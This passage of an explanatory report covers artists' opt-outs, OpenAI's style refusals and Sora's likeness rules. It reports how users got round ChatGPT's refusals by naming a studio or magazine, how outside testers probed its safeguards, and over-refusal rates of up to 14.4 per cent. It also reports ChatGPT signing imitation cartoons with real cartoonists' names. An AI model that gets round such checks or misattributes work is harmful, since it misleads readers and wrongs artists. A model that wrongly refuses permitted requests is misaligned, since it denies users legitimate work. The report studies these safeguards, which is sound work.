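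Without the list of training images, researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour which images were used. The Decoder expected that Stable Diffusion 3 might no longer reproduce some artists' styles. Su and colleagues found that artists' names had a weak effect in version 3.5. That result is consistent with the company having honoured the registry, but it is equally consistent with the company having kept every painting and trained on captions that didn't name the artists. Greg Rutkowski's case shows how easily users can mistake one change for another.

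A researcher with the model's weights could run a more direct test by comparing the model's training error on opted-out pictures with its error on similar pictures that nobody had opted out. A network tends to predict the noise slightly better for pictures it has trained on, but the difference would probably be tiny for a model trained on so many images. Even if the test suggested that the model had trained on Aske's ferry painting, the company could truthfully answer that it had skipped the registered addresses and found the painting in a fan's post.

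In its *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Brooks), the company argued that closed models depend on trust in the developer, while open ones "can earn trust through transparency". That argument is about weights that anyone can download and examine. Open weights help answer many questions about a model, but they don't include a list of the images it was trained on, which an artist who has opted out would need.

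### Consent by registry

The most detailed criticism of the scheme is in AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough*, which argues that Stability AI profits from the model while artists do unpaid work to stay out of it. Many artists don't know that developers have used their pictures. In early 2023, those who did know had to upload their images one at a time and mark the matches. At a minute per image and $15 an hour, opting out 100 million images would cost artists $25 million of their time, about a quarter of what the company had raised.

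The estimate shows who bears the cost of opting out, but it overstates what artists had spent by the deadline. At the same rate, the 40,000 images marked individually took about 670 hours, worth $10,000. Platforms and rightholders listed nearly all the rest in bulk, and Spawning later let people select many search results at once. The newsletter instead concludes from these numbers that opting out worked at any significant scale only when an organisation acted for artists. It blames the burden on the developers rather than on Spawning, whose founders had built the tool to help other artists.

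Some artists objected to the principle of opting out as well as the work it required. They wanted an opt-in system, in which developers would use only pictures that people had offered. They also resented having to register on a website and provide more data to leave a dataset they had never agreed to join.

Dryhurst thought most people would use a few models from large organisations, and he saw no reason why those organisations would refuse a ready-made list. Artists could then state their wishes once and have every developer receive them. He did not claim that the registry could stop everyone, since anyone can copy images from the web. He told VentureBeat that the agreement was a "great opportunity to set a precedent for AI art moving forward". The registry had some legal support in Europe, where rightholders can opt their works out of commercial data mining.

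His argument was reasonable in 2022, when no other channel between artists and developers existed at that scale. But it depended on other companies joining, and the largest did not. At the time of the deadline, OpenAI, Google and Midjourney offered artists no opt-out. Spawning later complained that developers were inventing their own procedures, including a form from Meta that did not seem to cover training on artists' work. According to *AI preferences and opt-out signals* by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, publishers had at least ten technical ways to refuse AI training by 2026, and these often conflict. The IPTC recommends thirteen techniques to publishers who want to opt out.

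The British government considered a national "do not train" registry but shelved it. Respondents to its consultation had said that individual creators could not opt out every copy of their work on every platform, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Spawning moved towards a form of opt-in. *Announcing Source.Plus* introduced a platform where developers could assemble collections of non-infringing images for training. Spawning's registry seems to have become less active. In April 2026, the entry *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* in a catalogue of data-licensing projects described the public site as under maintenance and dated its latest update to September 2025. It is unclear whether developers can still query the list. If they can't, the people who registered in 2023 have no lasting protection, because developers have to check the list again for each new model.

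### Tags, blocks and altered files

Platforms can also put a notice on the pictures they host. ArtStation introduced a "NoAI" tag in December 2022, after users filled its trending page with an anti-AI logo. Artists could apply the tag to one work or a whole portfolio, and the site's new terms prohibited automated systems from using tagged art. ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) said the tag would make artists' refusal clear "regardless of the state of copyright law". The company left the tag off by default, saying artists should be free to decide. PC Gamer's *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs* pointed out that the tag might have no effect unless developers chose to obey it.

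It was also an HTML tag, so it sat in the code of the web page. A program that uses LAION-5B's image addresses downloads each image without opening the page, so it could miss the tag even if its developer was willing to comply. DeviantArt, another art site, instead sends a notice in HTTP headers, short messages that a server attaches to each file. The most common program for downloading image datasets obeys these headers by default, though users can turn this off.

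Epic Games sold ArtStation in August 2026 to KitBash, a company that makes 3D art. In September the new owner applied the NoAI tag to all new and existing work by default, though artists can remove it. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that the site is also working with Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, to block known AI crawlers while admitting search engines. ArtStation promises not to license artists' work to AI companies, but it continues to allow AI-generated art. Plunkett (2026) reports in *ArtStation Has New Owners* that artists' reactions ranged from "finally" to "fine, but it's too late", and expects that AI companies have already copied the site many times.

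The blocking is probably more important than the tag because it keeps pictures from crawlers whose developers would ignore the tag. 404 Media reports that Patreon, where fans pay artists directly, has also begun to block known training crawlers across its site. However, Cloudflare can block only the crawlers it recognises, and ArtStation admits that it can't make public pictures impossible to scrape. Artists with their own websites have less help. Plagiarism Today's *Why I’m Giving Up on Blocking AI Bots (For Now)* (2026) argues that the operators of AI crawlers can ignore robots.txt without consequence, so a new licensing standard built on it gives them little reason to change.

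In November 2026 some artists were withdrawing from Instagram and Facebook, partly because their owner, Meta, had proposed new terms of service. CNN interviewed more than a dozen artists for an article that BNN Bloomberg carried. Some had stopped posting or turned to Patreon and Substack, and others were considering leaving Meta's platforms altogether. Leaving keeps new paintings off those platforms, but it doesn't remove old ones from existing training sets, and artists lose an audience that many rely on for sales.

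Artists who keep posting can first alter their files with Glaze or with Nightshade, which corrupts what a model learns from a picture. Researchers at the University of Chicago developed both tools, and others have found ways around them. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues showed that simple treatments, such as adding a little noise and then enlarging the image with standard software, let people imitate styles despite Glaze and similar tools. *LightShed* (2025), by Foerster and colleagues, describes a program that detected Nightshade with 99.98 per cent accuracy and could remove its effects. Glaze may still hinder a developer who collects billions of images and cleans none of them. It offers less protection against someone who trains an adapter on one artist's work and has only twenty or so files to clean. Artists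 also can't update a picture once somebody has downloaded it, so new methods may later defeat protection that works today.

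## OpenAI's opt-out form and its refusal of living artists' styles

When Spawning's deadline passed in March 2023, OpenAI offered artists no way to opt out. That September it announced DALL-E 3, the image generator it was adding to ChatGPT. Artists could now fill in a form to keep pictures out of future training, and the generator would decline requests for the style of a living artist. OpenAI later promised a better tool than the form but missed its deadline for it. The refusal has lasted longer, but it depends on the request naming the artist, and users have kept getting recognisable styles by naming a studio or a magazine instead.

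### One form for each picture

OpenAI acknowledged on the form that some owners "may not want their publicly available works used" in training, PetaPixel reported in *DALL-E 3 Announced, Photographers Can Opt Out of its Image Training Data* (2023). Artists had to submit every work separately with a detailed description. An artist who spent five minutes on each of 400 paintings would need about 33 hours, and a museum would need far longer. DIYPhotography suspected in *OpenAI lets artists opt out of AI training data* that OpenAI had made the process slow on purpose to keep as much data as it could.

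Asking for the picture had one possible advantage over Spawning's registry, which listed web addresses. A company that has the picture can search its training data for copies from any source, including the fan's post that Aske never found. But PC Gamer's *OpenAI's new DALL-E 3 AI image generator* pointed out that OpenAI doesn't share its training data. Artists therefore could not check whether it had searched or what it had removed.

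The form also covered only future models, not DALL-E 3. Even a later model trained without the picture might imitate the artist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping*.

### Blocking names in prompts

Artists did not have to do anything to benefit from the refusal. DeviantArt had taken a different approach in November 2022 with its own image generator, DreamUp. *Creatives Fight Back*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a form that let artists add their names, aliases and named creations to a list of blocked phrases. Anyone who posted a DreamUp picture on the site had to credit the artists who had influenced it. Users could report pictures that seemed to imitate an artist, and DeviantArt would ask that artist to judge unclear cases.

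DreamUp's list protected only artists who filled in the form, but they could choose which words to block. Aske could have blocked "J. Aske" and the title of her best-known series. OpenAI's rule in principle covers every living artist, including those who have never heard of it, but the software has to recognise that a name belongs to a living artist. DeviantArt also gave artists a say over finished pictures, which OpenAI's refusal does not. Neither company removed anything from its image model. DreamUp ran a standard copy of Stable Diffusion, so a user who found a name blocked there could type it into another copy.

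DALL-E 3 users reach the image model through ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, lists classifiers that check messages, text blocklists, and a step in which ChatGPT rewrites the prompt. Users could see the rewriting instructions by asking ChatGPT. The Decoder thought the text was genuine because different accounts received the same text. Under these instructions, ChatGPT could replace the name of any artist who had lived in the last 100 years with adjectives describing that artist's style, but could leave older names in place.

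If a user asked for a lighthouse in Aske's style, ChatGPT might therefore send the image model a prompt for a lighthouse at night, in thick gouache, with a single orange light. The prompt would omit her name, but the picture could still look a good deal like her work. The substitution probably protects famous artists least, because ChatGPT can describe their work accurately.

Early testers found gaps of this kind. According to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Free Users Can Now Generate Two AI Images Per Day* (2024), ChatGPT refused every request for a picture "in the style of" an artist, citing its content policy. Yet PetaPixel had recreated famous photographs and artworks by describing them. When Bloomberg's reporters asked for Spider-Man, ChatGPT declined but offered a more generic character. Bloomberg Law reports that such substitutes could still look like the original.

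These results are almost the reverse of what one would expect from copyright law. ChatGPT blocked the request for a style, which would probably have been lawful to imitate, but sometimes closely copied a photograph or a comic-book character, which might not have been lawful.

### Media Manager

On 7 May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators claim their works and state whether OpenAI could train on them. *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (Goldman, 2024) reported that OpenAI promised the tool by 2025. OpenAI said the software would itself identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video, which might have spared artists much of the work of filling in the opt-out form. Critics objected by the next day. One musician complained on X that the offer ignored the copyrighted work OpenAI had already scraped.

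OpenAI missed its deadline for releasing Media Manager. Its last public statement on the tool had come the previous August, when a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "still in development". PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) quotes a former employee who didn't think the company had treated the tool as a priority and told TechCrunch, "To be honest, I don't remember anyone working on it." This is one anonymous person's memory, and they may not have noticed a small team, but it is consistent with OpenAI's silence. By late 2026, the company still did not appear to have released Media Manager or a replacement.

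The tool would have been hard to build. Adrian Cyhan, an intellectual property lawyer, told TechCrunch that even YouTube and TikTok struggle to identify protected content, and that creators' rights differ between countries. OpenAI would also have had to settle rival claims to the same picture and find cropped or recoloured copies among a vast number of files. Still, OpenAI had chosen the deadline itself, and it could have started with a version for images alone, for which it already had an opt-out form.

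Ed Newton-Rex, founder of Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models trained with permission, objected to the plan whether or not it worked. "Most creators will never even hear about it, let alone use it," he said, and he expected OpenAI to cite the tool in its defence anyway. Individual artists had marked very few of the images on Spawning's list, which supports his first point.

### Studio Ghibli and the 2025 rule

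In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator, 4o image generation, to ChatGPT. It is an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model. It builds a picture in sequence, predicting each part from the parts before it, much as ChatGPT writes text. Users can also upload a photograph and have it redrawn.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the model can produce images resembling some artists' work when a prompt includes the artist's name. OpenAI said this had raised concerns among artists, so it took what it called a "conservative approach" and added a refusal that triggers when a user asks for the style of a living artist. The refusal did not remove the model's ability to imitate those artists.

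OpenAI had tried to block all pictures of public figures with DALL-E, but it let the new generator depict adult public figures unless they opted out. It wanted to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. OpenAI therefore protected living painters' styles by default but protected living politicians' faces only if they opted out, although the law usually gives people stronger rights over their faces than over their styles.

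Within days of the launch, users were redrawing family photographs, internet memes and the Turkish Olympic pistol shooter Yusuf Dikec in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. Miyazaki had once said he was "utterly disgusted" by AI animation, a remark quoted in the headline of Fortune's *Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (2025). Fortune reported that OpenAI largely encouraged the trend and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture on X.

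OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT still refused the styles of individual living artists but allowed "broader studio styles". Under that rule, ChatGPT should refuse a prompt that names Miyazaki but accept one that names his studio, Ghibli, even if both users want the same soft landscapes and round faces. It could produce millions of Ghibli pictures without breaking the rule. A user could also upload a still from one of the films and ask ChatGPT to make a photograph match it. OpenAI's description of the refusal does not mention uploaded examples.

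There is a reasonable case for treating a studio differently from a person. Many animators create a studio's style together, other animators borrow from it, and a family that redraws a holiday photograph in Studio Ghibli's style would not have commissioned the studio to do it. In the system card, OpenAI says its general aim is to maximise "helpfulness and creative freedom for our users" while limiting harm. Blocking every style associated with a company would block much of the ordinary vocabulary people use to describe pictures.

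The case is weaker for a studio whose best-known films come from one living director. Miyazaki gains little if ChatGPT rejects his name while the internet fills with pictures that people associate with him. Imitations can also attach a style to messages its makers never chose. GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* describes the White House joining the trend with a picture of an immigration arrest. Refusing prompts that name Miyazaki could not have prevented that use of the style.

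Stricter refusals also block more acceptable requests, an effect OpenAI measured for its policies as a whole. It reran thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around its safeguards. With checks only on prompts and finished images, the system avoided forbidden pictures in 95.5 per cent of cases and wrongly refused 5.9 per cent of acceptable requests. When ChatGPT could also refuse requests itself, those figures rose to 97.1 and 14.4 per cent. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, wrongful refusals rose only from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI gives no such figures in its discussion of artists' styles, so nobody outside the company can tell how often the refusal misses a living artist or wrongly blocks someone, such as an artist working in her own style.

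### What OpenAI tested in 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes the company's later safeguards in more detail. The system first checks the request. A second model then examines the text and any uploaded images, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The check on the finished picture is the most promising one for styles.

OpenAI tested these checks with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the generator's standard mode, an automated grader judged that 685 of 3,112 pictures broke the rules. The prompt check would have caught 529 of them and the image check 598. Together they would have caught 658, leaving 27. The image check added 129 pictures that the prompt check had missed, nearly a fifth of the total, whereas a refusal that acts only on artists' names has no image check to catch what it misses.

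OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports, by category, the share of test prompts that led to a forbidden picture reaching the user. For the Sunburst version of the new model, this ranged from zero for extremism to 2.86 per cent for wrongdoing. The other categories include sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, politics, and a group covering religious figures and compromising depictions of real people. The overall rate was 1.09 per cent, compared with 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant.

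OpenAI mentions artists' styles in neither card and reports no tests of them, so the 2026 cards do not establish whether the newer models inherited the refusal. They may have, since OpenAI says it built the safeguards for 2.5 on those for 2.0, which it built on those for 1.5. But in 2025 it had described the refusal as a choice for "this version of 4o image generation".

OpenAI could test the refusal with the same method. It could request the styles of a few hundred living artists, asking for each by name, by nickname, by description and with an uploaded painting, and report how often the system refused. When the system did produce a picture, OpenAI could also report how closely it matched the artist's work, compared with a picture made from a plain prompt.

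OpenAI has changed a similar rule about authors' styles without announcing it. On 15 July 2026, the research outlet No Latency published an audit of five chatbots, in which ChatGPT refused to write in the style of living authors but agreed to imitate dead ones. By 27 July, Ars Technica found that it was also avoiding the styles of dead authors, including Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published model rules from December 2025 contained no such restriction on text. OpenAI did not respond to Ars Technica's questions.

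The Next Web inferred that OpenAI had extended its restriction from living authors to all authors still in copyright. When Engadget asked for a mystery in the style of Agatha Christie, who died in 1976, ChatGPT replied that her works were still protected. But that rule wouldn't cover Dickens, who died in 1870 and whose copyright expired long ago, so either the rule is broader or ChatGPT applies it inconsistently.

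ChatGPT still offers a substitute when it refuses, as it did with DALL-E 3. When asked for a chapter in Stephen King's voice, it proposed character-driven horror with "small-town dread". According to The Next Web, this is legally cautious because copyright does not protect a general mood. In the No Latency audit, Perplexity also refused to imitate living authors, Claude and Copilot complied with caveats, and Gemini complied without any. The audit covered only 35 responses, but it suggests that the refusals reflect each company's policy rather than what the models can do.

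### Signatures on imitation New Yorker cartoons

In August 2026, after the deaths of the singer Dolly Parton and the actor Tim Curry, a cartoon of the two entering heaven spread widely online. It carried the signature "BLOPER", used by the *New Yorker* cartoonist Brendan Loper, but Loper had not drawn it. A fan of Parton's had asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon" and posted the result on Facebook, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026). Strangers wrote to Loper to ask whether the cartoon was his.

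Somebody had warned Loper about another signed imitation in May, and over the summer he found more on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Andrew Deck, investigating for the journalism publication Nieman Lab, documented more than 15 *New Yorker* cartoonists whose signatures had appeared on ChatGPT's pictures, including Emily Flake, Harry Bliss and Liza Donnelly. In Deck's own tests, ChatGPT also signed cartoons as George Booth and Saul Steinberg, who are both dead, according to an extract in The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026).

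The Parton fan named a magazine but no artist, so a refusal based on artists' names did not apply. The request resembled the ones for Studio Ghibli, except that *The New Yorker*'s style comes from individual cartoonists who sign their own work. The model had probably learned to put a name in the corner of such drawings, just as it might learn to put one orange light in a harbour by Aske. By reproducing that feature, it also revealed the individual artists behind what OpenAI might call a broader style.

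The signatures are strong evidence that the model trained on signed cartoons, but they don't show how OpenAI obtained them. OpenAI declined to explain. Condé Nast, which owns *The New Yorker*, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024, but the terms are secret. A spokesperson for the magazine told Nieman Lab that the magazine had never allowed any language model developer to train on its cartoons, and that its standard freelance contracts do not permit such licensing. OpenAI could also have collected reposted copies from social media, and an opt-out by the magazine or Loper could easily have failed to cover those copies.

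After Nieman Lab contacted OpenAI, ChatGPT began to answer requests for *New Yorker*-style cartoons with a warning that the prompt might violate "our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content". The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker* attributes this wording to OpenAI. The company could evidently restrict a broader style quickly once a journalist asked about it. But when Nieman Lab published its report, ChatGPT was still putting real cartoonists' names on some generic cartoons. It had learned to add signatures to cartoons in general, so a rule about the words "New Yorker" could not stop them all.

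A check on finished images should detect signatures much more reliably than styles, because a signature is a small piece of writing in a predictable place. OpenAI already examines every picture for other violations. The check would still miss some scrawled signatures, and it would need to allow artists to put their own names on pictures, but OpenAI could simply tell the generator to leave drawings unsigned unless the user asks.

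Loper already knew that AI companies were collecting his work, but he saw the false signature as worse. *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It felt very much like a violation of my personhood." He signs only work he wants people to recognise as his, and calls his signature a "certificate of authenticity". Cartoons often lose their captions and credits when people share them, so the signature may be the only way for a reader to find the artist.

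One unimpressed reader of The Daily Cartoonist commented that a photocopier can also copy a style and a signature. But somebody who photocopies a Loper cartoon knows whose it is. The Parton fan had not asked for Loper's name and may not have recognised it, and the people who shared the picture had good reason to think Loper had drawn it. Another reader, Mark Mayerson, suggested that cartoonists register their signatures as trademarks, so that somebody would have to pay for misusing them.

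Leaving out the signatures would address Loper's complaint about his name, but it would do little for Jason Adam Katzenstein, another of the cartoonists, who objects to the imitations themselves. He told Nieman Lab that they were an attempt to "render individual cartoonists obsolete because we cost money and take time".

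## Sora and requests to remove a person's likeness

Actors and the families of dead celebrities got quicker results from OpenAI than the cartoonists did. On 30 September 2025 the company released Sora 2, a model that generates short videos with sound, along with an app for sharing them. Within three weeks OpenAI had changed its rule on fictional characters, blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and tightened its checks after the actor Bryan Cranston appeared in videos he had not agreed to. OpenAI made these changes in the product around the model, and did not mention removing anyone's likeness from Sora's weights in its public statements about them.

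### October 2025

OpenAI launched Sora 2 with opposite defaults for living people and fictional characters. Living people had to opt in by recording a "cameo", a video of themselves speaking, shot from several angles, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*. They then decided who else could put them in videos, and could withdraw that permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included them, even another user's draft, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). Studios had to opt their characters out. If Nickelodeon didn't want SpongeBob SquarePants in Sora videos, it had to ask OpenAI to block him or complain about each video.

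The app was invite-only, but it quickly filled with clips of SpongeBob and characters from *South Park*, *Dragon Ball Z* and *Rick and Morty*, according to Cartoon Brew, an animation news site. Talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out. On 3 October, Sam Altman wrote that rightsholders would get more control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". He offered to share revenue with those who allowed their characters to appear, and said some "edge cases" would still get through.

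Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore* presents this as a concession to the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios. But the association made its public demand the following Monday, after Altman's post. Its chief executive, Charles Rivkin, argued that OpenAI, not the studios, was responsible for preventing infringement. Some users were furious about the new rule, and one wrote that copyrighted material was "the only reason this app was so fun".

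Meanwhile, users were making videos of dead celebrities. On 7 October Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams. Kelly Carlin, the daughter of the comedian George Carlin, was getting emails about such videos every day. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reports that OpenAI said representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to block those figures' likenesses. The company did not clarify how recent a death had to be.

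King was assassinated in 1968, so he was not recently deceased. Sora users had made videos of him stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and saying racist things. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused all videos of him at the estate's request. *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* (Graves, 2025) quotes the joint statement, in which OpenAI offered other estates the same option and no longer required a recent death. According to the statement, families "should ultimately have control over how their likeness is used".

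Cranston's complaint was different because OpenAI had required consent for the use of his voice and likeness from the start. On 20 October he issued a joint statement with OpenAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (2025), the agencies CAA and UTA, and the Association of Talent Agents. It acknowledged that Sora had generated his voice and likeness without his consent. OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards, and promised to act quickly on future complaints.

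### Prompt checks, output checks and consent records

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards at launch. Classifiers first checked the prompt and any uploaded image, and could block the request before Sora generated a video. If the request passed, a second set of checks examined the video's frames, a transcript of its sound and a written description of the scene. One of these checks used a separate AI model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies. A person's cameo served as a record of their consent, so users with permission could generate videos of them, subject to further checks for nudity, graphic violence and fraud.

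A prompt check can catch Cranston's name but may miss "the chemistry teacher from *Breaking Bad*". The output check would then have to recognise his face or voice. The joint statement does not explain which check failed in Cranston's case or how OpenAI fixed it.

OpenAI tested the output checks with thousands of prompts designed to produce forbidden videos. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora, which tries to comply with every request, and measured how many of the resulting videos the checks caught. For sexual content that used a person's likeness, the checks caught 98.4 per cent of forbidden videos and correctly allowed 97.6 per cent of acceptable ones. But the published results have no category for harmless-looking videos of people who had not consented, which would include one of Cranston ordering coffee. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the safeguard that mattered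 most to him worked, before or after the October changes.

OpenAI could have tried to remove Cranston from the weights, but researchers have found that later training can bring an erased celebrity back. Sora's weights were also private, so users could reach the model only through OpenAI's checks. This made a product-level block more useful than it would have been for Stable Diffusion, and the block let OpenAI act within days. But the company can lift a block as quickly as it imposes one, and it described the block on King as a pause.

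### The living and the dead

By the end of October, how Sora treated a face depended on whether the person was alive and, if not, whether someone had asked for it to be blocked.

| Who appears in the video | Rule at launch | Rule after the October changes |
|---|---|---|
| A living person | Blocked unless the person consented through a cameo | The same, with stronger checks |
| A public figure who died recently | Allowed; OpenAI soon said that estates could ask for a block | Allowed unless the estate asked for a block |
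| A historical figure | Allowed | Allowed unless the estate asked for a block |
| A fictional character | Allowed unless the owner objected | The owner decides |

OpenAI justified the rule for the dead by citing "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. This is a good argument, because playwrights, film-makers and satirists have always portrayed the dead without asking their descendants, and requiring permission would let families suppress portrayals they disliked. King's daughter Bernice did not think the Sora videos deserved that defence, and wrote in a post that "they were foolishness" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*).

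Munshi (2025), in *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, explains that in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court held that speech does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. A federal judge has also struck down a California law against political deepfakes during elections. But the First Amendment limits what governments can forbid, and OpenAI is a private company, so it was probably free to block King from the first day or to block nobody. OpenAI therefore weighed free speech by choice, not because the law required it to.

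The value of free expression also fits OpenAI's rules poorly. Mocking politicians in power is among the strongest cases for it, yet Sora blocked videos of living politicians while users made videos of Princess Diana and Kurt Cobain. Six months earlier, OpenAI had chosen nearly the opposite rule for its image generator, partly to allow satire. The company said Sora's rules were stricter because video with sound is more realistic. That is a good reason for caution about living people, who can lose money or votes because of a convincing fake. It explains less well why the families of dead people had to find the videos and object.

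OpenAI blocked every video of King on request, so a pupil could no longer use Sora to make a film about the march on Washington. Graves worries that a company that grants such requests to a sympathetic family might also grant them to a president who threatens its data-centre deals. A rule that distinguished between uses could reduce both problems, but OpenAI would have to judge what each video was for.

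Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the King agreement left it unclear whether the families of other historical figures would have to apply case by case. Three weeks later, Munshi found that the likenesses of other historical figures were still available. OpenAI eventually also cracked down on videos of Michael Jackson and the children's television host Fred Rogers, but AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that it acted only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union.

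### Why likeness requests moved faster

OpenAI blocked depictions of King 16 days after launching Sora and reached an agreement with Cranston four days later. Artists who objected to imitations of their style had waited much longer, often without result. Stability AI never answered Carolyn Henderson's request on behalf of her husband, and Greg Rutkowski's name stopped working in Stable Diffusion mainly by accident.

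Part of the difference may be technical. Software can compare a face in a video with photographs of the person and calculate how closely they match. King's face has much the same proportions in every photograph, whereas two of Jorun Aske's harbours might share only thick gouache and an orange light. The usual style score could not separate some painters from the painters most similar to them. But King's face was as easy to match on 30 September as on 16 October, so the ease of matching cannot explain why OpenAI changed its mind. It also did not protect Cranston, whose face appears in years of television. At most, it explains why OpenAI could block a likeness quickly once it had decided to.

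A removal request is also easier to handle when it is clear who is entitled to make it. Cranston can prove that he is Cranston, and King's estate has recognised authority over his image, while dozens of animators might have a claim to Studio Ghibli's style. Rutkowski is as easy to identify as Cranston, but he had no legal right to the style he wanted protected. In California, heirs control the use of a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, and a 2024 state law requires performers' consent for digital replicas. Rosenberg notes in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that some states have no right of publicity.

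OpenAI invited requests to remove a dead person's likeness from "authorized representatives or estate owners", which might exclude a close relative, such as a daughter, who doesn't control the estate.

Bargaining power explains more of the timing. In the second week of October, CAA, which represents Scarlett Johansson and Brad Pitt, and UTA, which represents Greta Gerwig and Ben Stiller, opted their clients out of Sora. UTA called the use of performers' work and likeness without consent "exploitation, not innovation". OpenAI needed the agencies and their clients because it hoped to license characters and sell video tools to the industry. It later agreed to a deal with Disney that would have added more than 200 characters to Sora and included a $1 billion investment in OpenAI.

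The episode with fictional characters supports this explanation. Altman gave way to the studios in three days, faster than OpenAI acted for either King or Cranston, even though no real person's face was involved. The studios had copyrights, lawyers and something OpenAI wanted. There was much public sympathy for Zelda Williams and Kelly Carlin, whose fathers were recognisable, but OpenAI initially responded by describing a procedure that estates could use.

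Still, OpenAI had the cameo rule in place at launch, without anyone having to bargain for it. From the start, it also blocked prompts for music that imitated living artists, so its early protections covered more than faces. It may have anticipated the complaints most likely to end in court, or simply thought that using a living person without consent was wrong. Outside pressure then determined how carefully OpenAI enforced those rules and how far it extended them.

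People without agents or a union benefited from the stronger checks but would find it harder to report a failure. In Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, said that even rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material.

### The end of the app

At launch, Sora restricted uploads of photographs that showed real people. OpenAI relaxed this consent rule on 23 March 2026, letting users turn pictures of friends and relatives into videos if they declared that everyone shown had agreed (OpenAI, *Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). People made cameos of themselves, but with these uploads users declared consent on behalf of others, and OpenAI does not describe asking the people shown. It partly compensated with stricter limits on what the videos could show.

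A day after the new rule, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora to save computing power and staff time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The Disney deal ended before any money had changed hands. The app closed on 26 April, and the closing date for Sora's API is 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OpenAI also said it would permanently delete data associated with people's use of Sora, which presumably includes their cameos.

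After the app closed, the public could no longer use the model, but the model still existed. In October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to pass Sora to a start-up that makes AI video tools for film-makers, a plan first reported in The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora at OpenAI. According to 智东西's Chinese summary of the report, *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), the two sides had not settled whether the start-up would receive the weights, but it would be able to customise the model heavily.

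If the start-up gets the weights, the model will probably still be able to generate Cranston and King. The prompt checks, output checks and list of blocked people are separate from the model, so OpenAI would have to hand them over or the start-up would have to build its own. OpenAI also made its promises to the union and the estate only on its own behalf. A buyer might choose to repeat them, especially if it hopes to sell to Hollywood, but the joint statements do not cover what happens if the model changes owners.

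### Likeness law in late 2026

SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, welcomed the agreement with OpenAI but wanted its protections "enshrined in law". The laws and bills since then, some of which were already in progress, mostly concern sharing a finished image or video.

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that don't comply. The Act doesn't require developers to stop their models from producing these images. It also would not have helped King's estate, because a video of him robbing a grocery store is degrading but not intimate.

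The NO FAKES bill, which was still before Congress in late November, would cover that kind of video. OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA and the agencies endorsed it in the Cranston statement.

Most of the bill's duties would fall on people who share replicas and on platforms. The version introduced in April 2025 also covered products and services designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas, which is the closest it came to regulating models themselves. That provision could apply to a LoRA adapter trained on one actress's face, a type of file that Civitai banned in 2025. It would probably not apply to a general video generator such as Sora, which has many other uses, so OpenAI could support the bill without accepting much responsibility for what its models can produce.

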